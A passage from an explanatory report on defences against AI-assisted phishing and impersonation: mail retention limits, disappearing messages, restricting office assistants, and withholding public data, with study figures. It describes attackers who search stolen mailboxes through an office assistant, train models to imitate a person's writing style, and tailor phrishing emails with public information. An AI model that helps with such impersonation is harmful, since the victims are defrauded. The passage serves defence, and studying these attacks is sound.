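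The evidence for these controls is mostly anecdotal. In Heiding and Lermen's study, for example, a bank declined the retired doctor's payment. None of the trials described earlier compared losses with and without a hold or a second approval, so the case for them depends on calculations like the one above.

### Leaving less to steal

Organisations and individuals can also reduce the material an intruder can use to seem familiar. If a mailbox holds ten years of email received at a steady pace, deleting everything older than 90 days removes about 97.5% of it, including most mentions of old holidays, birthday presents and passwords. This protects personal questions and code words as identity checks.

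Limits on how long messages are kept give less protection to pending business. An invoice due on Friday is among the 2.5% of messages that remain, and the operators of the Emotet malware preferred the newest conversations. The limits may also do little to stop someone from imitating a person's style. Somebody who sends 50 chat replies a day writes 4,500 in 90 days, and in the Princeton experiment 4,000 examples were enough to train a fairly convincing imitation.

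Disappearing messages do the same for chats, if both people's copies are deleted and neither person has a backup or a screenshot. Encryption alone isn't enough. Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer argue in *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP*, the paper that introduced OTR, that most social conversation online should have forward secrecy, meaning that a key stolen today can't decrypt messages intercepted earlier. But a thief who opens the chat app can read whatever it has saved without decrypting anything. Deletion also has drawbacks, because firms must keep some records by law and people like to keep their old conversations.

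Limiting what an office assistant can read would slow an intruder like Barracuda's testers. A company could confine the assistant to recent mail, exclude the finance folders, or require a fresh login before it searches the whole mailbox. But the intruder could still search by hand. Services like EvilTokens run their own models on stolen mail, so the company would also have to limit bulk copying of mailboxes. These suggestions are based on how the attacks work, and none of the studies described here tested them.

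Public data is the only raw material whose effect researchers have measured, and they did so by adding it to emails, not by removing it. At Braunschweig, emails that a model tailored with public information drew 330 clicks. Generic emails to the same people would have drawn about 177 at the control group's rate, so hiding the information might have prevented up to about 150 clicks. The true number is probably lower, because the tailored emails also had more interesting topics and a university can't hide its researchers' publications. It could more easily stop publishing who reports to whom, the information Bethany and colleagues used to work out whose supervisor to impersonate.
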